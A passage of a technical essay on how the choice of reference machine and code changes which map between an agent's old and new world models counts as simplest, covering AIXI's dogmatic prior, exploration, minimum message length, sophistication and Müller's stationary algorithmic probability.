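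The guarantee for prediction is also much weaker for systems that only approximate a universal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected loss on sequences from one machine's mixture is at most η bits more than the ideal. Suppose that changing the machine changes the description length of any environment by at most c bits. If the environments then follow the second machine's prior, the average excess error is at most of the order of

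c + 4ᶜη.

For c = 10, the factor 4ᶜ is about a million. For Tromp's two languages, c could be as large as 617, and 4⁶¹⁷ has 372 digits. The real error may be far smaller, but an upper bound this large gives no practical assurance.

### A dogmatic map

The dogmatic prior has a close counterpart among maps. Suppose an agent lives in a windowless workshop. Its old world model contains three places: the workshop (utility 0.1), a garden (utility 1) where its microphone picks up birdsong, and a pit (utility 0) where the microphone picks up nothing. In the old model, leaving the workshop leads to the garden or the pit with equal probability. In the new model, leaving always leads to a yard, and the door locks behind the agent. The yard is in fact full of birds. The map φ sends the yard to the garden, and the map ψ sends it to the pit. Both maps send the workshop to itself.

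While the agent stays inside, both maps predict the same readings, so the gap between them doesn't change. If ψ is shorter by a single bit, the agent expects a utility of 0 outside and 0.1 inside, so it stays in the workshop forever. Leaving would immediately show that φ is right, but as with the dogmatic prior, the agent has no reason to leave given what it currently believes.

The dogmatic prior needs odds of about 100 to 1 when ε = 0.01, because AIXI averages over environments. The simplest-map rule uses only the shortest map, so a head start of one bit is enough. An agent could average over maps as well, giving each one a weight of 2^(−length). If ψ is h bits shorter than φ, the expected utility of the yard is then

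1/(1 + 2ʰ).

This is more than 0.1 as long as h is less than log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. An averaging agent would therefore leave the workshop if ψ had a one-bit head start, but not if the head start were seven bits.

Similar maps exist for many policies. If a policy keeps the agent in one part of its new world, a misleading map can agree with the correct one there and send every state outside that part to the worst state in the old model. This map usually needs extra bits on an ordinary machine to specify the boundary, but it has the shortest description of any map on a machine that outputs it after reading a single 1.

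The indifference prior has a counterpart on the ring of eight cells. It uses a machine on which every program for a map starts with three extra bits, which give a number k from 0 to 7. The machine runs the rest of the program on U and then rotates the resulting map by k cells. All eight rotations of a map have the same description length, because changing k turns a program for one into a program for another. An ordinary program for U needs only 3 extra bits to run on this machine, since k can be zero. An agent that averaged over the rotations would be indifferent between all the cells.

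### Where the comparison fails

AIXI's prior covers all computable environments, so it always includes one with endless zero reward. A map can only use the old model's states and their existing utilities, so it can't make the agent expect a terrible state if the old model has none. Leike and Hutter mention a similar exception for AIXI-like agents, which eventually act optimally if every environment in the class lets them get from any state to any other and their planning horizon keeps growing. But a misleading map can do damage even without a terrible state. On the ring with a landmark, an agent that valued cell 2 and used φ₃ settled in the wrong cell, although no cell had a utility below 0.

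Maps also have to fit the dynamics. Only eight functions from one ring to the other preserve them, whereas an environment in AIXI's prior can do anything after a forbidden action. A rule that checked the dynamics of the whole new model, and not only the agent's record, would reject many maps with strange exceptions in places the agent hasn't visited. It wouldn't reject either map of the yard, because the old model gives the garden and the pit equal probability.

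The problem is also worse for maps because the agent's input doesn't include its utility. AIXI receives its reward as part of its input, so a good reward after a forbidden action refutes the dogmatic environment. An agent that uses a translated utility function detects only birdsong or silence, so it gets no such evidence.

Leike and Hutter prove that bad machines exist by deliberately constructing them. Their theorems don't imply that an ordinary programming language would make AIXI dogmatic or give the pit a shorter description than the garden.

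### Adding exploration

The bias persists because a Bayesian agent stops exploring when it expects exploration to reduce its reward. Leike's thesis describes a theorem by Laurent Orseau showing that this can happen with every universal prior, not just contrived ones. At some point, the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough. If the environment then changes in a way that only exploration would reveal, the agent can miss half of the maximum reward forever.

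One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. The agent BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn enough. If its planning horizon grows slowly enough, its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every environment, whatever the reference machine. An agent using Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The thesis proves that its expected shortfall also goes to zero. With ε = 0.01, an agent with a dogmatic prior would draw an environment that doesn't punish departures from π about once in a hundred draws. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the dogmatic prior as a known weakness of AIXI, with Thompson sampling as a remedy.

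The method can be applied to maps. If ψ has a head start of 7 bits, the agent in the workshop would draw φ about once in 129 draws, and would then leave and hear the birds. With a head start of 100 bits, it would need about 2¹⁰⁰ draws to get φ, so a long-run guarantee would be of little use. On the ring without a landmark, the agent would keep moving from cell to cell forever as it drew different rotations.

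Exploration can also be fatal. If the yard had been a pit, the same draw would have trapped the agent there. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. To be certain of finding the best policy in every environment, an agent has to try everything, including the traps. Once it is in a trap where all actions are equally bad, it counts as acting optimally whatever it does.

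### Excluding unnatural machines

Leike and Hutter suggest treating the machines in their proofs as unnatural and ask what other properties a good machine should have. Requiring short interpreters between a machine and a standard machine, in both directions, would limit the bias, but the standard machine would still have to be chosen. Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by comparing interpreter lengths, but did not succeed.

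*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) takes up their question and proposes symmetry conditions on the intelligence score. A simple example shows how symmetry could weaken a dogmatic prior. Suppose a prior must give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. The environment that gives only zeros after any departure from π then has a mirror image that gives only ones. If the ordinary mixture is symmetric too, both environments make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, so the data can't tell them apart, and leaving π is worth about 1/2. The prior could then keep the agent only on policies with an expected value of about 1/2 or more.

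Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the dependence either. Young considers an agent with a prior over machines, each of which supplies a prior over sequences. He proves that this yields the same class of predictors as single machines do. The weights on the machines are still a free choice, so someone could give a bad machine most of the weight.

### Using fear as a safeguard

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the mechanism behind the dogmatic prior to make an agent safer. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, trying something new offers little gain and, under its prior, risks a large loss. A trusted mentor, such as a human operator, takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

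The mentors also do the exploring. At step t, one of them takes over at random with probability t^(−1/3), which is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that its own planning will never be the first to cause an event E, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, if

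L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E. The guarantee covers harmless new events as well, so the agent may miss out on achievements that its mentors can't manage. Like AIXI, it isn't computable.

The size of L needed for protection still depends on the reference machine. If changing the machine makes the description of E ten bits longer, L has to be about a thousand times larger to give the same protection.

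Mentors could help with some misleading maps. A mentor who took over in the workshop and walked out into the yard would let the agent hear the birds, which would settle the choice between φ and ψ. On the ring without a landmark, a mentor who knew the right cell could take the agent there, but the agent would learn nothing about which rotation was correct.

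## How the coding of the maps changes the winner

Even with a fixed reference machine, people who compare maps have to choose a simpler code, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Their choice can change which of two maps is shorter, even when there are only eight maps.

### Four codes for eight rotations

On the ring without a landmark, only the code for the maps can separate the rotations φ₀ to φ₇. The Elias gamma code, a common code for whole numbers, writes n in binary and adds a zero in front for every digit after the first, so a reader can tell where the number ends. The codewords for 1, 3 and 8 are 1, 011 and 0001000. The codeword for n takes 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits.

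The rotations still need numbers. Counting upward makes φ₀ number 1 and φ₇ number 8. We could instead start with φ₀ and work outward in both directions, in the order 0, +1, −1, +2, −2, +3, −3, 4. φ₇ is then number 3, because turning the ring by 7 is the same as turning it by −1.

Other codes don't favor any rotation. One could use three bits to specify one of eight maps. Another could cover every one-to-one matching between the two rings. There are 8! = 40,320 of these, so specifying one takes log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits.

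| Map | Gamma code, numbered upward | Gamma code, numbered outward | Fixed-length number | Number in a list of all matchings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₀ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 15.3 |
| φ₁ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15.3 |
| φ₂ | 3 | 5 | 3 | 15.3 |
| φ₃ | 5 | 5 | 3 | 15.3 |
| φ₄ | 5 | 7 | 3 | 15.3 |
| φ₅ | 5 | 5 | 3 | 15.3 |
| φ₆ | 5 | 5 | 3 | 15.3 |
| φ₇ | 7 | 3 | 3 | 15.3 |

Suppose the choice is between φ₂ and φ₇. With upward numbering, φ₂ is shorter by 4 bits and the agent goes to cell 6′. With outward numbering, φ₇ is shorter by 2 bits and the agent goes to 1′. Both numberings are reasonable. The agent can only step clockwise, so it needs seven steps to make the turn φ₇ represents, which suggests counting upward. Geometrically, a turn of one cell is equally small in either direction, which suggests counting outward.

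The best argument for the fixed-length code is that it minimizes the length of the longest codeword. By Kraft's inequality, a code that gives one rotation fewer than 3 bits must give another more than 3. The gamma code averages 4.25 bits over the eight rotations, partly because it reserves codewords for numbers above 8. But a class with infinitely many maps can't have a fixed-length code, so any code for it must favor some maps over others.

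The invariance theorem doesn't limit these differences, because it compares universal machines, and a simple code can't imitate another code. On a ring of 2²⁰ cells, a turn of one cell anticlockwise takes 41 bits with upward numbering and 3 bits with outward numbering. The description of φ₂ is 38 bits shorter than that with upward numbering, a gap that grows with the ring, but 2 bits longer with outward numbering. On a universal machine, both maps have short programs, since a program can subtract one from the number of cells.

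### Relabelling the cells

Renaming the cells has the same effect as renumbering the maps. With upward numbering, φ₀ is the shortest map because it sends the first new cell in the list to the first old one. If we rewrite the same new model so that the list starts with the cell previously called 5′, φ₃ becomes the map that sends the first new cell to the first old one. Its length falls from 5 bits to 1, and the length of φ₀ rises from 1 bit to 5.

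Old cell 0 is the valuable one, so the agent goes to whichever new cell is first in the list. This violates de Blanc's condition that labels should make no difference. Averaging each map's length over the eight possible starting cells would satisfy the condition, but every rotation would then be 4.25 bits long. Using the shortest length under any labelling also fails, because every rotation would take 1 bit and there are only two one-bit codewords. A code can therefore either ignore the labels and leave the tie in place or use them to break it arbitrarily.

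### How precisely to state a parameter

Some maps contain real numbers, which a finite code usually has to round. Suppose an agent's old world model has four kinds of seed. Live wheat and live barley always sprout, and dead wheat and dead barley never do. The new model adds a hybrid seed, which sprouts 20 percent of the time. The map φ sends each hybrid seed to live wheat with probability 0.2 and otherwise to dead wheat. The map ψ does the same with barley. Both maps give the same predictions, but an agent that values only wheat would grow hybrids under φ and ignore them under ψ.

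Let θ be the probability that a hybrid seed counts as live, and let δ be the distance between neighboring values of θ that the code can express. There are about 1/δ values, so stating one takes log₂(1/δ) bits. A smaller δ makes the map longer. A larger δ makes the data longer, because the nearest available value fits less well. For n seeds, rounding adds on average about

nδ² / (24 θ(1 − θ) ln 2)

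bits to the description of which ones sprouted. The total is shortest when

δ = √(12 θ(1 − θ) / n).

With θ = 0.2 and 100 seeds, the best δ is 0.14, and the parameter takes 2.9 bits. With 10,000 seeds, the best δ is 0.014, and the parameter takes 6.2 bits. In both cases, rounding adds about 0.7 bits to the code length of the data. Using 100 times as many seeds adds ½ log₂ 100 ≈ 3.3 bits to the parameter, which explains the usual rule of about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter.

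By this rule, ten bits for each probability in de Blanc's corridor map suits about a million observations. With 100 observations, the map's 15 free probabilities would take about 50 bits instead of 150.

*Minimum Message Length and Statistically Consistent Invariant (Objective?) Bayesian Probabilistic Inference* (Dowe, 2008) compares two standard penalties for extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, which is equivalent to the 1978 version of the minimum description length principle, adds ½ log n per parameter. Akaike's information criterion adds a fixed 1.44 bits. Suppose a map has one more parameter than its rival and shortens the description of 10,000 observations by 4 bits. It wins under Akaike's criterion but loses under the Bayesian one, which adds 6.6 bits for the extra parameter.

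### Probabilities or odds

A code for θ also requires a choice of coordinates. It could encode the odds, θ/(1 − θ), instead of a probability. Suppose it encodes the odds of whichever kind of seed comes first in the old model's list, and the list happens to be live wheat, dead wheat, dead barley, live barley. The odds are then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for φ and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for ψ.

With 10,000 seeds, the best precision in probability is 0.014 for both maps, which corresponds to a step in the odds of 0.022 near 0.25 and 0.35 near 4. If the code allows odds up to 100 and divides them into equal steps, φ takes log₂(100/0.022) ≈ 12.2 bits and ψ takes log₂(100/0.35) ≈ 8.2 bits, so the barley map wins by 4 bits. If the code uses the odds against the first kind of seed instead, the wheat map wins by 4 bits. If it divides probabilities into equal steps, both take 6.2 bits.

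Equal steps in one coordinate are unequal in another. Dowe gives the example of a cube with sides between 1 and 2 units long. If every length is equally likely, there is an even chance that the side is below 1.5 and the volume therefore below 3.375. If every volume is equally likely, the midpoint is 4.5 instead.

### The Wallace-Freeman estimator

Minimum message length, an approach to statistics that Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968, removes part of this problem. One of its standard approximations, the Wallace-Freeman estimator, chooses the θ that minimises

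−log₂ h(θ) + ½ log₂ F(θ) − log₂ p(D|θ).

Here h is the prior density of θ, D is the data, and F is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as θ moves away from the best value. For n seeds, F(θ) = n/(θ(1 − θ)), so ½ log₂ F(θ) equals log₂(1/δ) for the best δ, apart from a constant.

Changing the coordinates doesn't affect the result. It multiplies h and the square root of F by the same factor, so the changes in the first two terms cancel. For example, a prior that is uniform over probabilities has a density of 0.64 per unit of odds near odds of 0.25, and 0.04 near odds of 4. Multiplying these by the steps of 0.022 and 0.35 gives 0.014 both times, so each map again takes 6.2 bits.

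Many Bayesian methods give answers that depend on the choice of coordinates. Dowe explains that this happens when a method looks for the peak of a posterior density, because a density is a probability per unit, and stretching the units unevenly moves the peak. Message lengths are calculated from probabilities instead of densities, so they don't have this problem.

The estimator still needs a prior, and a uniform prior over odds up to 100 would bring the 4-bit gap back. Dowe accepts this and argues that, for many problems, an invariant method that converges to the truth seems to require some subjective prior knowledge. This applies especially when the number of parameters grows with the data, as it does when a map has a separate parameter for every state and the agent keeps discovering new states.

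### Normalised maximum likelihood

Normalised maximum likelihood avoids the prior on θ as well. It assigns one code length to a whole class of maps, such as all the maps that send hybrids to wheat with some probability. For each possible record D, let p̂(D) be the probability that the best-fitting map in the class gives to D. Adding p̂(D) over all possible records gives a total C, which is usually more than 1. Dividing each p̂(D) by C turns these numbers into a probability distribution, and the code length of D is

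−log₂ p̂(D) + log₂ C.

Two seeds have four possible records. If both seeds sprout or neither does, some θ gives the record a probability of 1. If only one sprouts, the best θ is ½, and the record has a probability of ¼. The total C is 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5, so not knowing θ in advance adds log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.3 bits to the description. For 10,000 seeds it adds about 7.0 bits.

Under the normalised maximum likelihood code, the coordinates don't matter because the best fit is the same whether the code uses probabilities or odds. No other code has a smaller worst-case excess length over the best map in hindsight. The wheat class and the barley class both take 7.0 bits, so they tie, as they should. In the foreword to Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), Rissanen writes that universal models, which include normalised maximum likelihood, allow "an objective comparison of alternative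 models regardless of their form".

For maps, this comparison is objective only after someone has chosen the classes. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 seeds sprouted. If the wheat class allows only multiples of 0.1 for θ, it has 11 members and adds log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits to the description length. If the barley class still allows every probability, it adds 7.0 bits. Wheat then wins by 3.5 bits, although both classes contain a map that fits perfectly.

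C is infinite for some classes, and Grünwald devotes a chapter to them. One example is the class of maps that add an unknown offset to a temperature. Limiting the size of the offset makes C finite, but the result then depends on the limit. With 100 readings and a typical error of one degree, allowing offsets of up to 10 degrees adds about 6.3 bits to the description length, while allowing up to 1,000 degrees adds about 13.0 bits.

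With several classes, a code must also specify which one it uses. This takes −log₂ w bits for a class with weight w, so weights of ¾ and ¼ make one class 1.6 bits shorter to specify than the other. Equal weights are possible only if the list of classes is finite.

Normalised maximum likelihood also doesn't rank prediction-equivalent maps within a class. On the ring without a landmark, there is only one possible record of a given length, and every rotation gives it a probability of 1. C is therefore 1, and the class adds 0 bits to the description length, but the agent still has to choose a cell.

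### Codes that can reuse a part

Code length can distinguish between models that make the same predictions if the code allows one of them to reuse parts. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) study this for cause and effect in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*. One of their examples uses data on physical health and sleep quality from several countries. A model can store either how common good health is and how sleep depends on health, or how common good sleep is and how health depends on sleep. Either way, it can express the same distribution.

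Suppose health and sleep are each either good or bad, and there are ten countries. The share of healthy people varies between countries, but sleep depends on health in the same way everywhere. The first model needs 12 numbers, one for each country and two shared ones. In the second model, all three numbers vary by country, so it needs 30. At 5 bits per number, the description lengths are 60 and 150 bits.

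This gap of 90 bits exists only if the code has an instruction for reusing one country's numbers in another. Without such an instruction, both models need 30 numbers and tie. Liang and colleagues prove that some machines in the restricted family they use favor the model in which fewer parts change between environments. They identify the choice of machine as the subjective part of their method and stress that the resulting causal direction is a property of the selected program, not of the data distribution.

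A map that applies one rule to many new states would benefit in the same way. Most practical languages can reuse a piece of code, so a preference for shared rules is easier to defend than one for upward numbering.

### Moving bits between the map and the data

Two-part codes can also divide their bits differently between the two parts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hybrid seeds sprouted. One code uses 4.5 bits to state θ to the best precision and 722.7 bits to record which seeds sprouted. Another code, which Grünwald and Vitányi apply to a series of coin tosses, uses 10.0 bits to state the exact number that sprouted and 716.9 bits to give the record's position in a list of all records with that number. Both totals are about 727 bits, but the first part is more than twice as long in the second code.

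The simplest-map rule uses only the total, so this wouldn't affect it. But when several maps have nearly the same total, an obvious tie-breaker is to choose the one with the shortest first part. Sophistication is the length of the simplest model that describes the data nearly as briefly as possible, and is meant to measure the structure in the data but not the noise.

The measure fails if the class contains a universal function, which takes a program as extra input and runs it. For maps, this function would take a new state and a program, and run the program to compute the old state. Stating it in Tromp's lambda calculus would take about 200 bits for any pair of world models. Everything that distinguishes one map from another, such as the number of a rotation or the treatment of carbon-14, would move into the second part, so the first part would be the same for every map. The total would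 increase by at most a constant.

The usual remedy is to allow only total functions, which give an output for every input. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, define the sophistication of a string x as the length of the shortest program p that computes a total function and, given some extra input d, outputs x with

|p| + |d| ≤ C(x) + c.

Here C(x) is the plain complexity of x, and the slack c is how many bits longer the description may be than the shortest one.

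The result can depend strongly on the slack c. Suppose the shortest description of a record is 1,000 bits long. Describing the record with map A takes 900 bits for the map and 100 for the data, a total of 1,000. With map B, it takes 20 bits for the map and 985 for the data, a total of 1,005. If c is 4 bits, only A is acceptable and the sophistication is 900. If c is 5 bits, B also qualifies and the sophistication drops to 20.

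Antunes and colleagues prove that such drops can be almost as large as possible. For large c, the sophistication of infinitely many strings falls by at least three quarters of the string's length when the slack increases by a fixed number of bits. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the slack and not a single number.

### Is there an objective measure of structure?

Several results favor sophistication. Models can be finite sets, probability distributions or total functions, and can be chosen by the length of the two-part description, by the fit, or by how typical the data are. Bédard calls the method robust because these choices all give essentially the same measure. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) similarly treats two definitions as basically equivalent. One requires the total description to be nearly as short as possible,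 and the other requires only that the data be typical of the model.

The robustness results are compatible with the sudden drops. They concern whole curves of sophistication against slack, and two curves count as close if shifting one a short distance in both directions makes it cover the other. The distance allowed is a constant times the logarithm of the data's length, which for a million-bit record is some multiple of 20 bits. If one definition's curve drops from 900 to 20 at a slack of 5 bits and another's does so at 25 bits, the curves are close, but at a slack of 10 bits the first definition gives 20 and the second gives 900. The results therefore don't help much with a tie of a few bits.

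Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, argue that many existing definitions of sophistication are unsound and that an objective measure may be impossible. In a talk on this work, *The problem of Sophistication*, they explain that switching reference machines changes description lengths by only a constant, but the slack that determines which models are acceptable is also a constant. The switch can therefore move models into or out of the acceptable set, and the sophistication can then change by far more than a constant.

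Bloem and colleagues call one of these problems underfitting: too much of the structure ends up in the second part. Requiring total functions excludes universal functions, but a universal function with a time limit is total. They set the limit with Ackermann's function, which grows so fast that the limit affects only programs with extremely long running times. On some reference machines, the method always selects this time-limited function for ordinary data. The measured amount of structure in a television broadcast would then be a small constant, and all its landscapes and dialogue would count as noise.

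The other problem is overfitting. A model can contain the whole record, so that its length is about K(x) and the second part is empty. People usually ignore such models because they expect a simpler model to be acceptable too. Bloem and colleagues show that on some machines every other model gives a total description that is longer by an arbitrary constant, so none falls within the slack. The sophistication then equals the Kolmogorov complexity, and random noise counts as having as much structure as possible.

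Some definitions have a further problem because they measure a model by the part of the shortest program that specifies it. A universal machine can specify other machines very inefficiently, for example with exponentially long rows of zeros. Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes on such a machine, because a program can first switch to a more efficient universal machine, but the part that specifies the model can become extremely long. Measuring each model by its own shortest program solves this problem but not the other two.

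At least one variant depends less on the machine. *m-sophistication* (2010) defines a version based on running time, and changing the underlying universal prior changes its value by only a logarithmic amount. But it still depends heavily on the slack, because for infinitely many strings, increasing the slack by a constant reduces its value by almost the length of the string.

The most extreme examples may have little practical importance. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a simple distribution is very likely to fit a string sampled from it well. They consider it a philosophical question whether strings without a simple, well-fitting model occur in the real world. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds that such strings exist, but that no one can prove a specific string is highly sophisticated. It also notes that many objects that look complex, such as two fluids mixing, have little sophistication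 because a short program with unlimited time can reproduce them.

These defenses matter less for maps. A reference machine that gives the wrong result for a television broadcast has to be specially designed, and the sophistication falls by 750,000 bits only for a very unusual string. But a drop of 20 bits is enough to change which map an agent uses, and this requires only two maps with nearly equal totals, such as A and B.

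### What this means for a tie-breaker

Maps between world models can avoid some of these problems. If each map is a plain function from new states to old states, it has no extra input, so a program can't be hidden in the second part. Measuring the data term as −log₂ p under the old model prevents this too, because the old model is fixed.

Overfitting is also harder, since a map can only use predictions that the old model already makes. On the ring with a landmark, no map can give a sensor report a probability above 0.9, so a thousand reports take at least 152 bits under any map. This protection is weaker for rich world models. The diamond-making agent's old model allows any arrangement of atoms, including a machine that plays back the agent's entire record. A map that sends the current state to that arrangement would fit the record perfectly, but its description would have to include the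 recording.

A variant called coarse sophistication removes the remaining dependence on the slack by adding the slack to the quantity to be minimised, which amounts to counting the first part twice. Map A then scores 2 × 900 + 100 = 1,900 and map B scores 2 × 20 + 985 = 1,025, so B wins without a threshold. Changing the reference machine by a few bits changes these scores by only a few bits.

But counting the map twice is also a choice of code. Suppose A's map takes 30 bits and its data 970, while B's map still takes 20 bits and its data 985. If we count the map twice, A scores 1,030 and B scores 1,025, so B wins. If we count it 1.4 times, A scores 1,012 and B scores 1,013, so A wins.

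## Can one reference machine be singled out?

Many of these problems would disappear if one reference machine were clearly right. Every map would then have a single length, and a one-bit difference would settle a comparison as firmly as a thousand-bit difference. A machine that outputs a favorite map after reading one bit seems obviously unnatural, but it is hard to explain why without comparing it to another machine that already seems natural.

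### Computers that emulate each other

Müller's idea in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* was that unnatural universal computers are hard for other computers to emulate. For example, let s be the string of results from a million coin tosses. Let U_nice be an ordinary universal computer, and let U_bad be the same computer with s built in, so that the program 0 outputs s and every program for U_nice works with a 1 in front. U_bad can emulate U_nice with one extra bit, but U_nice needs about a million bits to emulate U_bad, because its program has to contain s.

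To turn this into a measure, he described emulation as a random walk. A computer C emulates D via a string x if C behaves exactly like D after reading x, so that C(xy) = D(y) for every string y. Feeding random bits into a universal computer therefore turns it into one computer after another. At each step, at least one of the two possible next computers is universal. The walk moves to a universal one, choosing each with probability ½ if both are. From U_bad, the walk always goes to U_nice, because the bit 0 leads to a computer that can only output s. Reaching U_bad from U_nice takes a specific sequence of about a million bits.

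The walk is a Markov process, so the probabilities for its next step depend only on where it is now. Some Markov processes have a stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies that are the same wherever the process starts. If this walk had one, we could use the frequencies as weights to average the probability of a string over all computers. Taking −log₂ of that average would give a description length that doesn't depend on choosing a particular machine and is hardly affected by computers like U_bad.

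### Why the walk never settles

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal computers. His proof uses a computer M₁ that divides its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block contains only zeros, M₁ runs everything after it on an ordinary universal computer. Otherwise, M₁ outputs a 1 for each complete block.

M₁ is universal, because a single 0 at the start turns it into the ordinary computer. But a random first block contains only zeros with probability ½, a random second block with probability ¼, and a random third block with probability ⅛. The probability that this never happens is

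½ × ¾ × ⅞ × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that has passed ten blocks has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching a block of zeros. Each completed block leads to a new computer, so with probability at least 0.289 the walk moves through an endless series of different computers and never returns to M₁. Every universal computer can emulate M₁, so a walk from any starting point can enter this series. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each computer in the series mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

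He also gives a second proof, which shows more clearly why this fails. He applies a computable permutation of all strings, a rule that renames them one for one, to the outputs of every computer. This doesn't change the walk's probabilities, because if C turns into D after reading a 0, the renamed C turns into the renamed D. So if a stationary distribution existed on all universal computers, every string would have the same probability as its renamed version. For any two strings, some renaming turns one into the other, so all strings would be equally probable. That is impossible, because infinitely many equal positive numbers can't add up to 1 or less.

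### Renaming

Müller gives this result a physical interpretation. To measure the complexity of a gas's state, we first have to write the state as a string, and we could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. Any two such encodings are related by a computable permutation, so changing the encoding renames the states. Müller concludes that "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence", whether by his method or by a similar one. His theorem covers only the random walk, so the wider conclusion rests on the argument that any other method would also have to deal with renaming.

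On the ring of eight cells, this method either leaves the eight rotations tied or breaks the tie in a way that depends on which set of computers we use. Let σ be the permutation of strings that turns the written table for each rotation φₖ into the table for the next, with φ₇ going to φ₀, and leaves all other strings alone. Consider a set of computers that does have a stationary distribution. If renaming by σ leaves the set unchanged, Müller's symmetry theorem implies that all eight rotations have the same probability. If renaming changes the set, the renamed set also has a stationary distribution, in which each rotation has the probability that its neighbor had in the original.

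Müller shows that some smaller sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In his example, every computer starts to behave like a chosen universal computer V whenever a certain string u appears in its input. If u has two bits, a walk from any computer in the set reaches V in two steps with probability at least ¼. The walk therefore keeps returning to V, and V's long-run share is at least ¼.

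Within such a set, the weights no longer depend on where the walk starts. The averaging can also remove quirks of individual machines. If the set contains, for every computer, another that outputs the same bits with 0s and 1s swapped, then 10111 and 01000 have the same probability. But someone has to choose u and V, and V has a large share only because of that choice.

The weights are usually uncomputable. Müller proves a rough bound on the ratio between the weights of two computers, which depends on how many bits each needs to emulate the other. With the published interpreter sizes for Tromp's machines, the combinatory logic machine could have anywhere from 2⁻¹³⁰ to 2⁶¹⁷ times the weight of the lambda calculus machine. Knowing that a stationary distribution exists would therefore be little help in deciding which of the two machines to use when choosing between the greenhouse maps.

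### Short interpreters

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest a less ambitious test. A machine counts as natural if a standard machine that everyone accepts has a short interpreter for it. Following Hutter's earlier work, they assume that any two natural systems have short interpreters for each other. They consider machines with an arbitrary string built in "a philosophical nuisance" that appears only in contrived examples.

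They support this with an example from ordinary computing. Someone could design a programming language in which the variable j stands for a long random string, so that "print j" is a complete description of the string. But a computer has to translate the program into assembly language, the basic instructions of its processor, before running it, and the whole string reappears in the translation.

The test works well for long strings. If we allow interpreters of up to 300 bits, U_bad fails because it has a million-bit string built in. The test works less well for maps, because good maps tend to be short. Suppose the code that checks the first bit of a program takes 50 bits. A machine can then have any map of up to 250 bits built in and still pass. Every map between the two rings of eight cells fits within this limit, because a full table takes only 8 × 3 = 24 bits.

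The test also needs a standard machine to start from, and the choice can change the result. Suppose we count a machine as natural only if the interpreters between it and the standard machine have at most 200 bits in each direction. If we start from Tromp's lambda calculus machine, combinatory logic fails, because the published interpreter in one direction takes 617 bits. The lambda calculus machine fails for the same reason if we start from combinatory logic. These results could change if someone finds a shorter interpreter.

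A limit of 650 bits would admit both machines, which give different results for the greenhouse. A generous limit also allows the accepted machines to be far apart. If each is within 650 bits of the standard machine in both directions, an interpreter between two of them may take up to 1,300 bits each way, and the gap between two maps may change by as much as 2,600 bits.

Rathmanner and Hutter write that looking for the most natural machine to serve as the standard is "obviously a circular endeavor". They also point out that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way to encode programs, and that it may be easier to argue for a natural encoding. The greenhouse example gives little support to this suggestion, since both of its encodings look natural but favor different maps.

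Their main defense is that having a fixed standard matters more than having the best one. For maps, this has a good practical argument behind it, because people who commit to a machine before they see the candidate maps can't choose one that favors the map they already wanted. But a convention only gives everyone a reason to use the same machine, not a reason to believe that the shortest map on that machine is the correct translation.

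### The machine as a statement of prior knowledge

Ray Solomonoff, who invented universal priors, spent years looking for an objective reference machine. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, quotes his later admission that he had long considered the dependence on the machine "a serious flaw in the concept". In his late papers, Solomonoff accepted the choice of machine as a subjective way to express prior knowledge. Wallace and Dowe took a similar view in a 1999 article on minimum message length and Kolmogorov complexity.

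The best argument for this view is that choosing a machine is the same as choosing a prior. Every universal machine defines a prior that assigns each sequence the probability that the machine outputs it when coin tosses supply the program. A theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter implies that this prior is always a weighted mixture of all effective hypotheses, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Conversely, every such mixture with effective weights comes from some machine. A Bayesian who accepts that a prior expresses someone's starting assumptions should therefore accept that a machine does too.

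Hutter argued that the weights 2^(−K(ν)) are optimal, which would have been a reason to prefer them whatever one already knew. He relied on their universality, meaning that no other effective weights exceed them by more than a constant factor. In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, Sterkenburg (2017) proved that every mixture of this kind can be rewritten with universal weights. Universality therefore doesn't single out any one mixture, and Sterkenburg calls the claimed optimality meaningless.

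### What could we know about maps in advance?

If the reference machine encodes prior knowledge, we need to ask what prior knowledge about maps would be. No published work appears to address this, but the greenhouse example suggests one kind. The old model had a single temperature because the greenhouse had a single thermometer. If that thermometer hung in the air, the old number was an air temperature, which favors the map to the first coordinate. The thermometer's location is a fact about how the old model was made, and neither world model contains it.

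The ring can have a similar history. Suppose the agent made the new model by copying the old one and adding a prime to each label. The matching numbers are then evidence for φ₀, even though the structure of the two rings does not support it.

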